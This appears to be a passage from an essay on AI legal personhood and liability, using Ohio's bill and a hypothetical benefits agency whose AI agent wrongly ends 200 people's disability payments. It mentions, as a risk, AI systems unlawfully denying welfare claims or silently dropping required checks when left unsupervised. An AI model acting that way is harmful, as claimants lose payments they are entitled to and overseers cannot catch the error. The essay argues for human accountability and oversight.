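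The registry that Blycha and colleagues propose would likewise treat agents as legal objects, not persons. They add that the law must settle who owns what an agent earns as well as who pays for the harm it does. Ohio's bill assigns both the earnings and the liability to the people responsible for the system. This is sensible because anyone who claims an agent's profits also shows its victims whom to hold liable.

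### The welfare argument

Some people want rights for AI systems for the systems' own sake, arguing that if a system could suffer, people would have duties towards it, as they do towards animals. Anthropic describes the moral status of its model as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review. But a system that deserved protection might still be unable to pay damages, and companies can pay damages even though they feel nothing. The welfare argument therefore has no bearing on the accountability argument. Ohio's bill combines the two issues by declaring AI systems nonsentient in the same section that denies them personhood, though its rules on who pays would work just as well without the declaration.

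### What personhood would add to the benefits case

Suppose each of the 200 people who wrongly lost their disability payments is owed $9,000, for a total of $1.8 million. At present, the agency owes all of it. If the AI agent were a legal person with a $1 million fund, and the law made it liable instead of the agency, each claimant would receive about $5,000. If the agency also remained liable, each would receive the full $9,000, the same as if the AI agent were not a legal person.

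They would not get a better explanation either. If a tribunal summoned the agent as a party, version C would attend and describe decisions that version A had made. The legal person could keep the same name throughout, as a company does when its staff change. Its debt would then survive each update, but the agency's debt also survives updates.

Personhood might even help the agency defend itself. Some statutes let an officeholder delegate decisions to a person, and Lord Sales warned against assuming that they allow delegation to a machine. If the AI agent were a person, the agency could argue that parliament had allowed the delegation, and perhaps that the decision to end the payments was the agent's own. Any law that created electronic persons would have to rule out both arguments expressly.

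The Law Commission discusses AI systems that process welfare applications. It warns that without oversight they may unlawfully deny claims, and it asks how much human oversight they need. Giving such a system legal personality would not settle that question, because someone would still have to notice if it stopped asking for medical evidence.

Personhood would make a difference if the agency were immune from lawsuits, as the state was in the prison warden example. Claimants could then sue the agent and collect from its fund. But the state would have to provide the money, and a legislature willing to do that could simply waive the immunity.
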